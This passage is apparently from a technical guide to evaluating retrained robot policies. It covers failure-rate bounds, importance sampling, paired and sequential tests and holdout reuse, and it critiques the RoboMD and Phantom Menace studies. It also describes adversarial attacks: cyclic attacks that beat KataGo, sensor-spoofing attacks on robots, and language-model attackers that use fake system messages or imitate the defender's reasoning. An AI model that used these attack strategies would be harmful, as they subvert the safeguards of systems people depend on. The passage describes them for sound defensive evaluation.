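How often a search finds failures depends on the search method as well as the policy. In the spotlight tests by Watanabe and colleagues, the unaugmented policy failed far more often under random spotlights than in normal light, and every time under the optimised one. Even the figure for random spotlights isn't a failure rate in use, because the lamp colours and brightness were drawn at random from the widest possible range, and workplaces aren't lit that way. Similarly, *Evaluation as Evolution* reports that its generator found 9.01% more collisions than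 the strongest alternative on one set of driving data. This shows that the generator is better at finding collisions, but it doesn't measure how often the car would crash on an ordinary journey.

To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester needs scenarios drawn at random in the proportions expected in use. Suppose the plug company draws 300 such scenarios, runs each once and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The company can therefore give about 1% as a 95% upper bound. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of rollouts, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 rollouts without a failure. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

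Finding zero failures in 300 searched scenarios doesn't put an upper bound on the policy's failure rate in normal use. The search may have varied only the plug's shape, while the policy fails in 5% of normal use because of reflections from the socket. A search that finds no failures can still be strong evidence that a certain kind of failure is absent, provided that the same method finds faults of that kind when they are planted.

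The 300 random rollouts also have to come from different scenarios. If the company runs 30 scenarios ten times each, it has tested only 30 combinations of plug, position and lighting. Even if it sees no failures, up to about 10% of scenarios could still be bad. If the rollouts are in a simulator, the bound applies only to failures in the simulator.

### Turning searched samples into a rate

A tester can estimate the failure rate from searched samples if they know how much more often the search drew each scenario than normal use would. This method is called importance sampling. For a scenario *x*, let *p*(*x*) be its probability in use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the search. The weight is:

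*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed rollouts, divided by the total number of rollouts. A failure that the search made 25 times more likely than it is in normal use has a weight of 1/25.

Suppose plugs with wide rims meet sockets near the edge of the range in 2% of normal use. The company draws half of its 1,000 test scenarios from this region and half from everywhere else. Scenarios in the region get a weight of 0.04 (2% ÷ 50%), and the others get 1.96 (98% ÷ 50%). If the original policy fails in 200 of the 500 region scenarios and none of the others, the yield is 20%, but the estimated failure rate in normal use is 200 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8%.

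The calculation must include every scenario the sampler drew, not only the worst ones, and *q* must be above zero wherever the policy might fail. Many searches don't meet these conditions. The cross-entropy method draws from an explicit distribution, so the tester can record *q* for every draw. An evolutionary search that repeatedly copies and alters its worst scenarios has no simple formula for *q*, but the tester can use its results to design a sampling distribution and draw new scenarios from it. *Evaluation as Evolution* notes that rare-event simulation with such methods commonly relies on simplified traffic models, which can make the scenarios less realistic.

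#### Why old weights fail after retraining

The most efficient sampler for the original policy concentrates on the places where that policy fails. Suppose the company tunes its sampler until 98% of the scenarios come from the wide-rim region. The estimated failure rate for the original policy is still 0.8%, and it varies much less from one test to the next than an estimate from 1,000 ordinary random rollouts.

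Retraining then reduces the failure rate in the wide-rim region to 1% but raises it slightly everywhere else, also to 1%. The true failure rate in use is therefore 1%, a little higher than before.

| Region | Share of normal use | Share of tuned sampler | Weight | Original policy fails | Retrained policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide rim, socket near the edge | 2% | 98% | 0.02 | 40% | 1% |
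| Everything else | 98% | 2% | 49 | Almost never | 1% |

In 1,000 rollouts, the old sampler tries only about 20 scenarios outside the wide-rim region, and there is an 82% chance that none of them fails. The company then estimates a failure rate of about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the true 1%. If one of them fails, its weight of 49 raises the estimate to about 4.9%. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but no single test can produce an estimate close to 1%.

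The usual error calculation doesn't reveal the problem in the first case, because it is based on the failures the company saw, all of which had tiny weights. The problem does show up in the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of all 1,000 rollouts' weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 21, so for a policy whose failures could be anywhere, the 1,000 rollouts are roughly as informative as 21 random ones.

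A simple protection is to draw half of the scenarios from normal use and half from the tuned sampler, and to calculate *q* from this mixture, so that no weight can exceed two. In the plug example, the mixture draws half of its scenarios from each region, as in the first calculation, and has an effective sample size of about 520. The retrained policy would fail about five times outside the wide-rim region, and the estimate would usually be between about 0.2% and 2%.

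The company could also fit a new sampler to the retrained policy, using separate rollouts for fitting and for measuring. If it knows little about where the new policy fails, plain random sampling is safer than a sampler tuned to the old policy.

### Comparing the two policies

#### Intervals

A success rate needs an interval that shows how much it could vary by chance. The simplest textbook interval works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. After 40 successes in 40 trials, for instance, it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed success rate *r* in *n* rollouts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

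[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 40 successes in 40 trials, the interval for the success rate runs from 91% to 100%. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, is usually slightly wider but guarantees at least the stated confidence, so it is the better choice for a safety limit.

Goel and colleagues ran 40 hardware trials each before and after retraining. With CS-1, the 95% Wilson interval is 12% to 38% before retraining and 77% to 96% after it. With CS-2, the intervals are 40% to 69% and 68% to 91%. These overlap slightly, but in a direct comparison, two equally good policies would differ this much less than 2% of the time. Testers should therefore calculate the difference itself, because overlapping intervals don't show that retraining had no effect.

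These formulas assume independent rollouts, but repeated rollouts of one scenario are independent only for a claim about that scenario. Srikanth and colleagues' figures for each instruction generator come from 1,000 rollouts but only 20 instructions. For a claim about new instructions, the tester should calculate one success rate per instruction and base the interval on how much those 20 rates vary.

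#### Paired scenarios

Some scenarios are harder than others, so testing each policy on a different set adds noise. Running both policies on the same scenarios removes much of it. *Copper-Policy* (2026) did this on a physical robot, running every policy on 50 trials per task from the same set of starting scenes. It also made some extra attempts with a rotated banana to explore a failure, and left them out of the score so they wouldn't affect the measurement.

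Suppose the plug company runs both policies once on the same 100 random scenarios:

| | Retrained policy succeeds | Retrained policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy succeeds | 78 | 2 |
| Original policy fails | 12 | 8 |

The success rates are 80% and 90%. A test that ignored the pairing would give about a 7% chance of a difference this large between equally good policies, which most researchers would call inconclusive. McNemar's test, designed for pairs, uses only the 14 scenarios where the policies had different results. If the policies were equally good, each of these scenarios would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would be about 1%.

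The tester should mix rollouts of the original and retrained policies in a random order, instead of finishing one policy's rollouts before starting the other's. Otherwise the effect of a worn gripper or a shifted camera could be mistaken for an effect of retraining.

#### Many comparisons

The more results a company checks, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If the plug company tests each of its 22 failure groups separately for a change in success rate, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group would be tested at a 0.23% false-alarm rate.

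Whether error rates need correcting for multiple tests depends on the claim. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested whether one policy was better than another on all three tasks. They allowed a 1% error rate for each task and gave 3% as the combined rate. This is stricter than necessary, because the claim requires all three tests to support it. If the claim is false for one task, it can pass only if that task's test makes an error, which happens at most 1% of the time. A claim that the policy improved on *at least one* task does need the correction.

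Strict correction for multiple comparisons can cause a safety check to miss real harm. When checking whether retraining made anything worse, the company can use the uncorrected 5% significance threshold to choose groups for a second look, then run fresh rollouts on those groups and apply the correction to the new results.

#### Sequential tests

Hardware trials take so long that testers are tempted to check the results as they go and stop once the difference looks convincing. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the rate of false conclusions, because each check gives a random difference another chance to look real. Adding trials after an inconclusive result causes the same problem.

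Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, lets the tester check the results after every pair of trials. The tester first chooses the maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false conclusion, such as 5%. STEP spreads this risk evenly over the possible trials. For each stage, it calculates which combinations of the two policies' success counts are far enough apart to justify stopping. This keeps the total risk within the limit for any success rate that two equally good policies might share. After each pair, the tester looks up the current counts and stops or continues.

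The table shows how many trials per policy STEP needed on results the team had already collected. The spill task and the first carrot task each compare one policy under two sets of conditions, and the other tasks compare two policies.

| Comparison | Success rates in the full data | Maximum trials | STEP stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel (hardware) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill (hardware) | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
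| Putting a carrot on a plate, more or less clutter (hardware) | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two VLAs (hardware) | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40.0% and 56.4% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The towel comparison is the closest to retraining, because the second policy is the first one after 70,000 more training steps. STEP would have stopped after 19 of the 50 trials for each policy. Raising the maximum from 50 trials to 500 moved the stopping point only to 23, so a high maximum adds few trials when the difference between the policies is large.

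Small differences are much harder to establish. Snyder and colleagues estimate that both carrot comparisons would need up to about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times what robotics studies normally run. If a company's policy improves by eight points on hardware, 100 trials will probably give an inconclusive result, which doesn't mean that the policies are equally good.

If the tester can't set a maximum number of trials in advance, another kind of sequential test remains valid however long it runs. The version that Snyder and colleagues tried needed 192 trials for the eggplant task, while STEP needed 131.

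STEP needs independent trials from a fixed set of conditions, so the tester can use it on random scenarios or reruns but not on the rollouts of a search that chooses each scenario from earlier results. It also treats the two policies' results as independent, so it isn't designed to take advantage of paired scenarios. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the difference between the policies, because the test stops when the gap looks large. A company that needs an accurate estimate of the gain should run a fixed number of trials.

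### Three kinds of seed

Robot studies often average over a few random seeds. *FAR* (2026), a study of robots that retry after failing, runs 50 episodes per task and reports the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. But "seed" can refer to three sources of variation, and varying one doesn't measure the effect of the others.

A rollout seed changes the randomness within one attempt, such as the noise in the policy's actions. A search seed changes which scenarios the search tries. A training seed changes the retrained policy, so the same starting policy and data can produce policies with different weaknesses.

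If a search finds no failures in three runs with different seeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a fourth run will find one is 63%. The bound falls to 45% after five such runs and 26% after ten. Three seeds are therefore weak support for a claim that a search finds nothing, even if each run used thousands of rollouts.

Testing several training seeds is necessary only if the claim is about the retraining method. A company that deploys one fixed policy has to test that policy, because an average over other policies doesn't measure its success rate. To claim that its method makes policies safer, a company has to retrain several copies with different seeds. If the copies' true success rates vary with a standard deviation of four points, the 95% margin for the method's average success rate is about ±10 points with three copies, ±5 with five and ±3 with ten, even with unlimited rollouts.

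There is no agreed standard for these numbers, but the calculations suggest the following minimums:

| Claim | Rollouts | Search seeds | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is unreliable in this scenario | About 30 new ones | None | The tested policy only |
| The policy fails less than 1% of the time in use | 300 random scenarios with no failures, more if any fail | None | The tested policy only |
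| This search rarely finds failures in the policy | The full budget for each run, plus reruns of apparent failures | Ten clean runs for a bound of about 26% | The tested policy only |
| This retraining method improves policies | The same random scenarios for every copy | Several per copy if the claim is about search results | At least five, or ten for small gains |

The last claim takes by far the most computing. Five searches of 4,000 rollouts against each of five retrained copies would need 100,000 rollouts, more than three times the plug company's budget of 30,000. With that budget, the company would do better to test only the policy it will deploy and limit its claim to that policy.

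## Testing again after each round of retraining

Developers will want to train on the failures that a held-out search finds, and they usually should. But that search then no longer works as a held-out test, just as the original search stopped being one after the first retraining. *Evaluation as Evolution* builds this cycle of searching and retraining into its method. In each round, a generator produces dangerous traffic for the current driving policy, which then trains on that traffic. The procedure ends with a round of training, so it never searches the final policy for failures.

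A test also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, if developers use its results only to make decisions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with random data. The researchers generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. They used half of the examples for training and held out the rest. Then they picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out half. The held-out examples had only helped to choose the attributes, but that was enough to inflate the score. A robot team makes the same mistake on a smaller scale whenever it keeps a change because the held-out score went up.

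### Repeated attack and defence in Go

The fullest experiment on repeated rounds comes from the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary played badly by human standards, but it won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then capturing the whole ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe. Amateurs can easily learn to defend against this "cyclic" attack.

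Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each one. The table gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier network it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

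| Defence | New adversary | Visits | Adversary wins | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on known attack positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Training on more attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Training on more attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
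| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Second separate cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Different type of neural network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using the first defence in the program's official training, starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained two new ones that beat it. One used another cyclic attack, and the other led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing.

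In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the new cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, starting from an earlier one, and it won 75% of its games. A team that only replayed known attacks would have missed this and concluded that the repair had worked. Training the new adversary took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

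#### Nine rounds of retraining

In each round of the second defence, the team trained the program partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. After nine rounds, the program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. The last adversary, which it had not trained against, still won 42% of games at the highest search setting.

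The attacks in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth adversary later beat the programs from those rounds too, even when the programs searched much more. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck while training. Their poor results could have been mistaken for a successful defence. A robot team can make a similar check by running its latest search on an older policy that once seemed free of failures. If it finds any, the earlier search was too weak.

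The two separate adversaries never had access to the intermediate versions of the program. They won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence offered some protection. But the ninth adversary won 59% at the same setting, so testing with only the two separate adversaries would have made the program look almost safe there.

Finding new attacks took much more compute than defending against them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defences took only 282. The 26% in the table makes the last attack's compute look small because it is measured against all the compute used on the program, including the program's original training and the eight earlier attacks.

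#### Changing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the older design was causing the weakness. The new program still lost 78% of its games against a retrained adversary. The 467% in the table is high mainly because the program had little training and the adversary started from an earlier network that had already taken a lot of compute to train. Training the adversary further took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program.

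None of the three defences withstood new adversaries. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, and a person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against all of them. Tseng and colleagues see some hope because defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. They suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find new ones using fewer resources.

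### Later results from games and language models

Later studies report mixed results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes tests in the video game StarCraft II, reports that simple retraining did not defend well against its attacks. *RvB* (2026) ran four rounds of attack and defence on language-model guardrails. The share of attacks the guardrails stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and later guardrails also did better against older attacks. *RvB* interprets this as a sign of resilience to unseen attacks, but the older attacks came from the same attacking system, and the final guardrails still let through more than half of the new ones.

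*CHASE* (2026) shows why a success rate alone can mislead. Over three rounds of training a language model, the average harm score on five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. Meanwhile, the trained attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but its successful attacks became much less convincing and much less harmful. Someone testing a robot policy should likewise record how serious each failure is, because a search may find more failures even when the policy has become safer.

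In an OpenAI experiment smaller than the one that produced GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together over a long run. Attack success dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks, such as a fake system message, appeared early in training, while more complex ones, such as text that imitated the defender's reasoning, appeared only later. A test during one of the dips could have made the defender look safe shortly before the attacker found a new strategy.

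The defender's robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily, so the training did more than replace one weakness with another. Robustness also rose faster and further than when the team trained defenders against attackers that didn't learn. Later attackers were generally better against both old and new defenders.

GPT-5.6 faced a different kind of test from the Go programs. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded, which looks far better than any result in Go, but GPT-Red had trained on models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues don't report training it further on GPT-5.6, though it could revise its attacks during the test. The new Go adversaries trained against the finished programs. The original cyclic adversary won no games against the retrained KataGo until researchers trained it further.

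There are also theoretical reasons to expect diminishing returns. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies classifiers that are repeatedly trained on their own failures. Suppose developers can always reduce the error on their current training data to a small fraction *ε*. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three classifiers has an error of around *ε*², provided the starting data resembles the cases that matter. An error of 10% would fall to roughly 1%, ignoring constant factors. Further rounds may bring no improvement, because new classifiers can fail on cases that earlier ones got right.

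This is a worst-case result, and the Go program avoided this forgetting, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. Shirali and colleagues also found that when some labels are wrong, a growing share of the examples the process collects are mislabelled. For a robot, the equivalent would be a training set that fills up with impossible scenarios and simulator faults.

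### From a board game to a robot

A Go adversary responds to every move, but no one in a factory chooses the socket's position to make the robot fail. Win rates in Go therefore can't be used to estimate how often a retrained robot would fail in use. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner. Researchers can simulate Go games for months, while a robot tester has less computing time per policy.

Even so, the Go experiments are strong evidence against relying on old failures as a test. They also suggest that a repaired weakness may return in a slightly different form. If the plug company retrains its robot on rims that catch on the socket, it should expect some to catch at other widths or angles, even if a technician would call it the same fault. Changing the type of neural network may not prevent this.

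The split of costs may also carry over. Retraining on known failures can be quick, while a good search for new ones may take most of the budget. A company planning several rounds should set aside money for the searches before it starts.

### Ways to make a test last

| Method | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A search kept out of training | Developers never train on its failures | Developers leave some known failures unrepaired |
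| A sealed reserve | The tester opens it once, for one fixed policy | Every new attempt at release needs another reserve |
| Pass or fail | Developers learn only whether the policy met a rule set beforehand | They don't learn what to repair |
| The Ladder | Developers see a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far | Small improvements don't show |
| The reusable holdout | Developers see the held-out score only if it clearly differs from their own | It needs many scenarios and eventually stops giving answers |

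A company can combine these methods, for example by reporting only pass-or-fail results from a search that it keeps out of training. Short answers help because, as Dwork and colleagues explain, *k* bits of earlier answers multiply the chance that the next result is misleading by at most 2 to the power of *k*. Three pass-or-fail answers therefore multiply it by at most eight.

Their reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, compares the developers' score on their own data with the held-out score. If the two are close, for example within four percentage points, it returns the developers' own score, so they learn only that it was about right. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed allowance. When the allowance is gone, Thresholdout stops returning scores. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false 63% result.

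#### How the Ladder works

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method designed for machine learning competitions, where many entries are scored on the same hidden data. If the questions are yes-or-no, an entrant can cheat an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random answers many times, keeping the submissions that got at least half right, and combining these by majority vote. The combined entry will score well on the hidden data used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on new data.

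The Ladder limits this by ignoring small improvements. The idea, as the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, is that researchers only care whether a model beats the previous best. Suppose the plug company keeps a fixed set of random scenarios and uses steps of five percentage points. If a new policy's failure rate is more than five points below the best reported so far, the company reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest five points. Otherwise it repeats the old figure.

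The proof starts with a single policy that the developers chose without any information about the scenarios. If the company runs it once on each of *n* scenarios, the chance that the measured failure rate is more than *ε* away from the true one is at most:

2 × e^(−2*ε*²*n*)

For a margin of five points (*ε* = 0.05), about 740 scenarios reduce this chance to 5%.

When developers choose later policies based on earlier answers, the formula no longer applies directly. Blum and Hardt solve this by counting every policy the developers could have submitted. They assume that the same answers always lead to the same next policy, so the number of possible policies, *N*, depends on how many different sequences of answers there are. The chance that at least one of these policies has a misleading score is at most *N* times the chance for a single policy.

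Ordinary scores rounded to five points can take 21 values in every round. Over ten policies, that allows about 830 billion possible policies. A Ladder score can only fall or stay the same, so there are about 14 million. To keep the total risk at 5%, the company needs this many scenarios:

*n* = ln(2*N* ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2*ε*²)

| Policies tested | Scenarios needed with a rounded score each time | Scenarios needed with the Ladder |
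|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 740 |
| 10 | 6,200 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 61,000 | 11,400 |

The Ladder's step can add another five points of error, so the reported figure is within ten points of the best policy's true failure rate. The method is most useful when developers test many policies. Several groups testing on the same data should share one Ladder, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of groups if each has its own.

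These are worst-case calculations. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed, because little overfitting had occurred.

For robots, drawing new scenarios is often better. The Ladder saves data, but every policy still has to run on the whole set, so ten policies on 4,000 scenarios would take 40,000 rollouts. With 300 new random scenarios for each policy, the company could measure all ten failure rates to within the same ten points, at the same confidence, in 3,000 rollouts. The Ladder makes more sense when new scenarios are hard to get, as with recorded accidents. But with only 300 recordings, the guarantee for ten policies would allow an error of about 23 points, including the five-point step.

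#### Why the guarantees don't cover an adaptive search

The Ladder and Thresholdout assume a fixed set of cases, drawn independently from the conditions that matter. An adaptive search chooses new scenarios for each policy, and each choice depends on earlier results, so the formula for *n* independent scenarios doesn't apply.

Limiting the search to pass-or-fail answers still reduces what developers can learn, but it doesn't give a numerical guarantee. The counting argument works only if the chance of a misleading result stays below the same limit for every policy the developers might submit. Random scenarios provide such a limit, but a search's chance of missing a serious failure varies from policy to policy and can rise after retraining.

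### A three-round schedule for the plug company

Suppose the plug company plans three more rounds of retraining before release. It assigns each search a single purpose before the first round. In every round, the developers search the current policy for failures and retrain it on them, and a separate tester then checks the new policy.

| Stage | Search used for training | Search used to guide development | Release reserves |
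|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Evolutionary search over plug shapes, 12,800 rollouts | Quality-diversity search over positions and lighting, 8,600 rollouts, pass or fail | Sealed |
| Round 2 | Same method, started afresh on the current policy | New run of the same method, pass or fail | Sealed |
| Round 3 | Same method, started afresh on the current policy | New run of the same method, pass or fail | Sealed |
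| Release | None | None | Tester opens reserve A |

The three rounds take 64,200 rollouts, not counting the retraining. The release test takes another 30,000, including rollouts in 300 random scenarios drawn after the developers have finished changing the policy.

The company sets the passing rule for the development search in advance, such as failing any policy that succeeds in fewer than half of 30 new rollouts of any possible scenario the search finds. If the developers can't work out why a policy failed, the tester may have to describe one cause. The tester should record the disclosure and treat that cause as training material from then on. Even without such help, a pass in round 3 is not independent evidence for release, because the earlier test results guided the developers' work.

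Two outside teams prepare reserve tests A and B, using different scores and variables from each other and from the development searches. They can't choose all the scenarios in advance, because an adaptive search needs the final policy, so each team seals its written method, software, starting points and budget. It first checks its search on the original policy and on planted faults, without showing the developers the results. The company may pay for a reserve test it never needs, but preparing both early prevents it from choosing an easier test after a failure.

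Suppose reserve A finds that the arm jams when the cable pulls the plug sideways. Once the tester has confirmed the failure, the company records the failed test and doesn't release the policy. It then has two main options:

- **Retrain the policy.** The failures from reserve A become training data, and the developers repeat the development test. The company then opens reserve B for the new policy. Rerunning reserve A now only checks the repair.
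- **Change the equipment.** The company could add a clamp that holds the cable still. The policy hasn't trained on reserve A, so the team can use it again to check whether the clamp works. If the clamp changes how the arm has to move, the company should also open reserve B before release.

The company shouldn't keep opening reserves until the policy passes one. Suppose each reserve has a 20% chance of missing the faults in a bad policy, and each retraining leaves the policy just as bad. The policy then has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. The company should therefore set a maximum number of attempts at the start and disclose every reserve it opened. If testing with reserve B also reveals a serious failure, the company needs a new reserve from people who haven't seen the first two, and probably a different approach to retraining.

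## Reporting the results

Customers and regulators usually see a written report of a held-out test rather than the rollouts. A reported success rate of 90% could mean that the policy has learned 150 old scenarios or that it has withstood several new searches, so the tester has to include enough information for readers to tell which.

### What a report should contain

1. The policy and the claim: the exact version tested, the claim about it, and the threat model.
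2. The retraining data: the found failures the policy trained on, any variants generated from them, and the share of original data.
3. The hold-outs: what the developers held out, when they fixed the split, and who saw any of the material before the test.
4. The searches: the method, score, variables, ranges, rollouts, seeds and stopping rule for each one.
5. The searchers' knowledge: whether they had the retraining recipe, detailed records or the policy's code, and what the developers knew about the searches.
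6. The controls: whether each search found failures in the original policy and in policies with planted faults, and how it compared with random sampling.
7. The confirmed failures: each failure mode, its severity, how often it recurred in fresh rollouts, and how many scenarios the tester discarded as impossible.
8. Ordinary performance: both policies' results on each undisturbed task, with any ability checks.
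9. The results: a figure for each search and one for all searches combined.
10. The gaps: conditions, equipment and combinations that nobody tested.

A reader can't interpret any of the success rates without knowing the retraining data and the hold-outs. Severity needs its own entry because a success rate counts all failures equally. In the spotlight study, Watanabe and colleagues also measured how far the arm strayed from its normal path in failed episodes. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the optimised light lowered the augmented policy's success rate by only three points, but in the worst failure the arm strayed by 64 centimetres. A deviation that large could matter more than the three-point drop if the robot is working near a person.

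### What existing guidance leaves out

The fullest guide to reporting robot tests is *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, by Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024). They recommend defining success in detail beforehand, because observers can otherwise disagree about the result. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two counted this as a failure and one as a success.

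They also ask for the number of trials, the starting conditions, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. Their example report compares two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14, but these rates don't show how differently the policies failed. In most of its failures, the first policy didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked it up every time, but sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place.

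*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real rollouts for each success rate, which keeps the margin of error within ten percentage points. For claims about unseen objects, it recommends counting the objects instead of the rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could have a failure rate of up to 13.9%, at 95% confidence. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes that every result come with a "harness card" that includes the number of runs and seeds and whether the simulated world pauses while the policy computes its next action.

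*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a difference between two policies' scores may come from how the tests were run rather than from the policies. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a reported fault in LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning toolkit, that made the sequence of starting states in LIBERO depend on when each policy finished. Two policies could then face different scenes in what looked like a paired test. Testers should save the starting state of every rollout so that they can check for this with the study's program, which compares the logs of two evaluations.

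*Mulligan* (2026) is a good example of how to evaluate policies over several rounds of training. In each round on the physical robot, its team scores all the policies on the same 50 starting states, none of which they used to collect training data. The evaluators don't know which policy is running until the session ends. This measures average success well, but it doesn't target the policies' weaknesses, because the starting states are spread evenly over their range.

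These recommendations are mostly about measuring a success rate properly, which is also necessary when reporting on a retrained policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues come closest to addressing retraining when they ask how the test conditions relate to the training conditions. They don't ask which failures the policy was trained on, how large the search budget was, what the searchers knew, or whether the search could find a planted fault, so a team could follow their advice completely and still test only on failures that had already been found.

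### RoboMD

Sagar and colleagues fine-tuned a cube-lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest, and its accuracy rose from 67.9% to 92.8%. They refer readers to a chart of 21 variations: four colours each for the cube, table and robot, three cube sizes, two table sizes and four lighting conditions.

The policy had probably trained on some of these variations. RoboMD's fine-tuning data took up 1.29 gigabytes. Other runs in the same comparison used 0.43 gigabytes per failure, which suggests that RoboMD's data covered three variations. The run on all failures used 9 gigabytes, about the amount expected for all 21 variations at that rate.

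The paper's two exact accuracy figures, 67.91% and 92.83%, may not cover all 21 variations. If each variation had 100 rollouts, an unweighted average over 21 couldn't equal either figure. An average over 12 could, allowing for rounding, and the appendix mentions fine-tuning on 12 table colours.

This uncertainty affects what the gain means. Going from complete failure to complete success on the three trained variations would raise the average over 21 variations by 14 points, so more than ten of the 25 points gained must have come from variations outside the training set. Over 12 variations, the same improvement would raise the average by 25 points and could explain the whole gain. A list of the test variations with a score for each would have settled the question.

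The result is better evidence that RoboMD selects useful training data. Another run with three failures and the same amount of data reached only 75.4%. But a run with six failures reached 64.8%, worse than before fine-tuning, so results may vary a lot between training runs. Sagar and colleagues give no rollout counts or training seeds for this comparison and report no new search against the fine-tuned policy.

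### Phantom Menace

Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, attacked robots' cameras and microphones with physical signals such as lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference. They define a clear threat model, in which the attacker can send signals to the sensors but can't edit the images digitally, and knows nothing about the policy's design or training data.

One study retrained four VLAs on data that included six simulated camera attacks, each at three strengths, then tested them on the same six attacks at medium strength. The largest gain was for OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Object tasks, where success under ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 66.6%.

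Lu and colleagues write that performance under medium attacks improved "across the board". In their tables, it rose in 72 of 96 combinations of VLA, task group and attack, stayed the same in five and fell in 19. The falls may be due to chance, since none was larger than 2.6 points. Even so, "improved in most combinations" would have been accurate.

The choice of medium strength is a bigger limitation. Before retraining, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.0% of LIBERO-Object rollouts under medium laser blinding and 5.6% under strong blinding. A good result at medium strength is therefore little evidence of robustness to strong attacks. Lu and colleagues also call the result robustness to "out-of-distribution" perturbations. The six attacks were unlike the original training data, but all of them were in the retraining data.

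An average can hide a large drop in ordinary performance on one group of tasks. They report an average drop of about 3% without attacks. The average over all 16 combinations of VLA and task group in their tables is 1.4 points, but one VLA, π0, fell from 85.2% to 77.4% on long tasks. They didn't test the retrained policies against the two microphone attacks or on the physical arm, where all four original policies had failed every trial under laser blinding.

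### Two older driving studies

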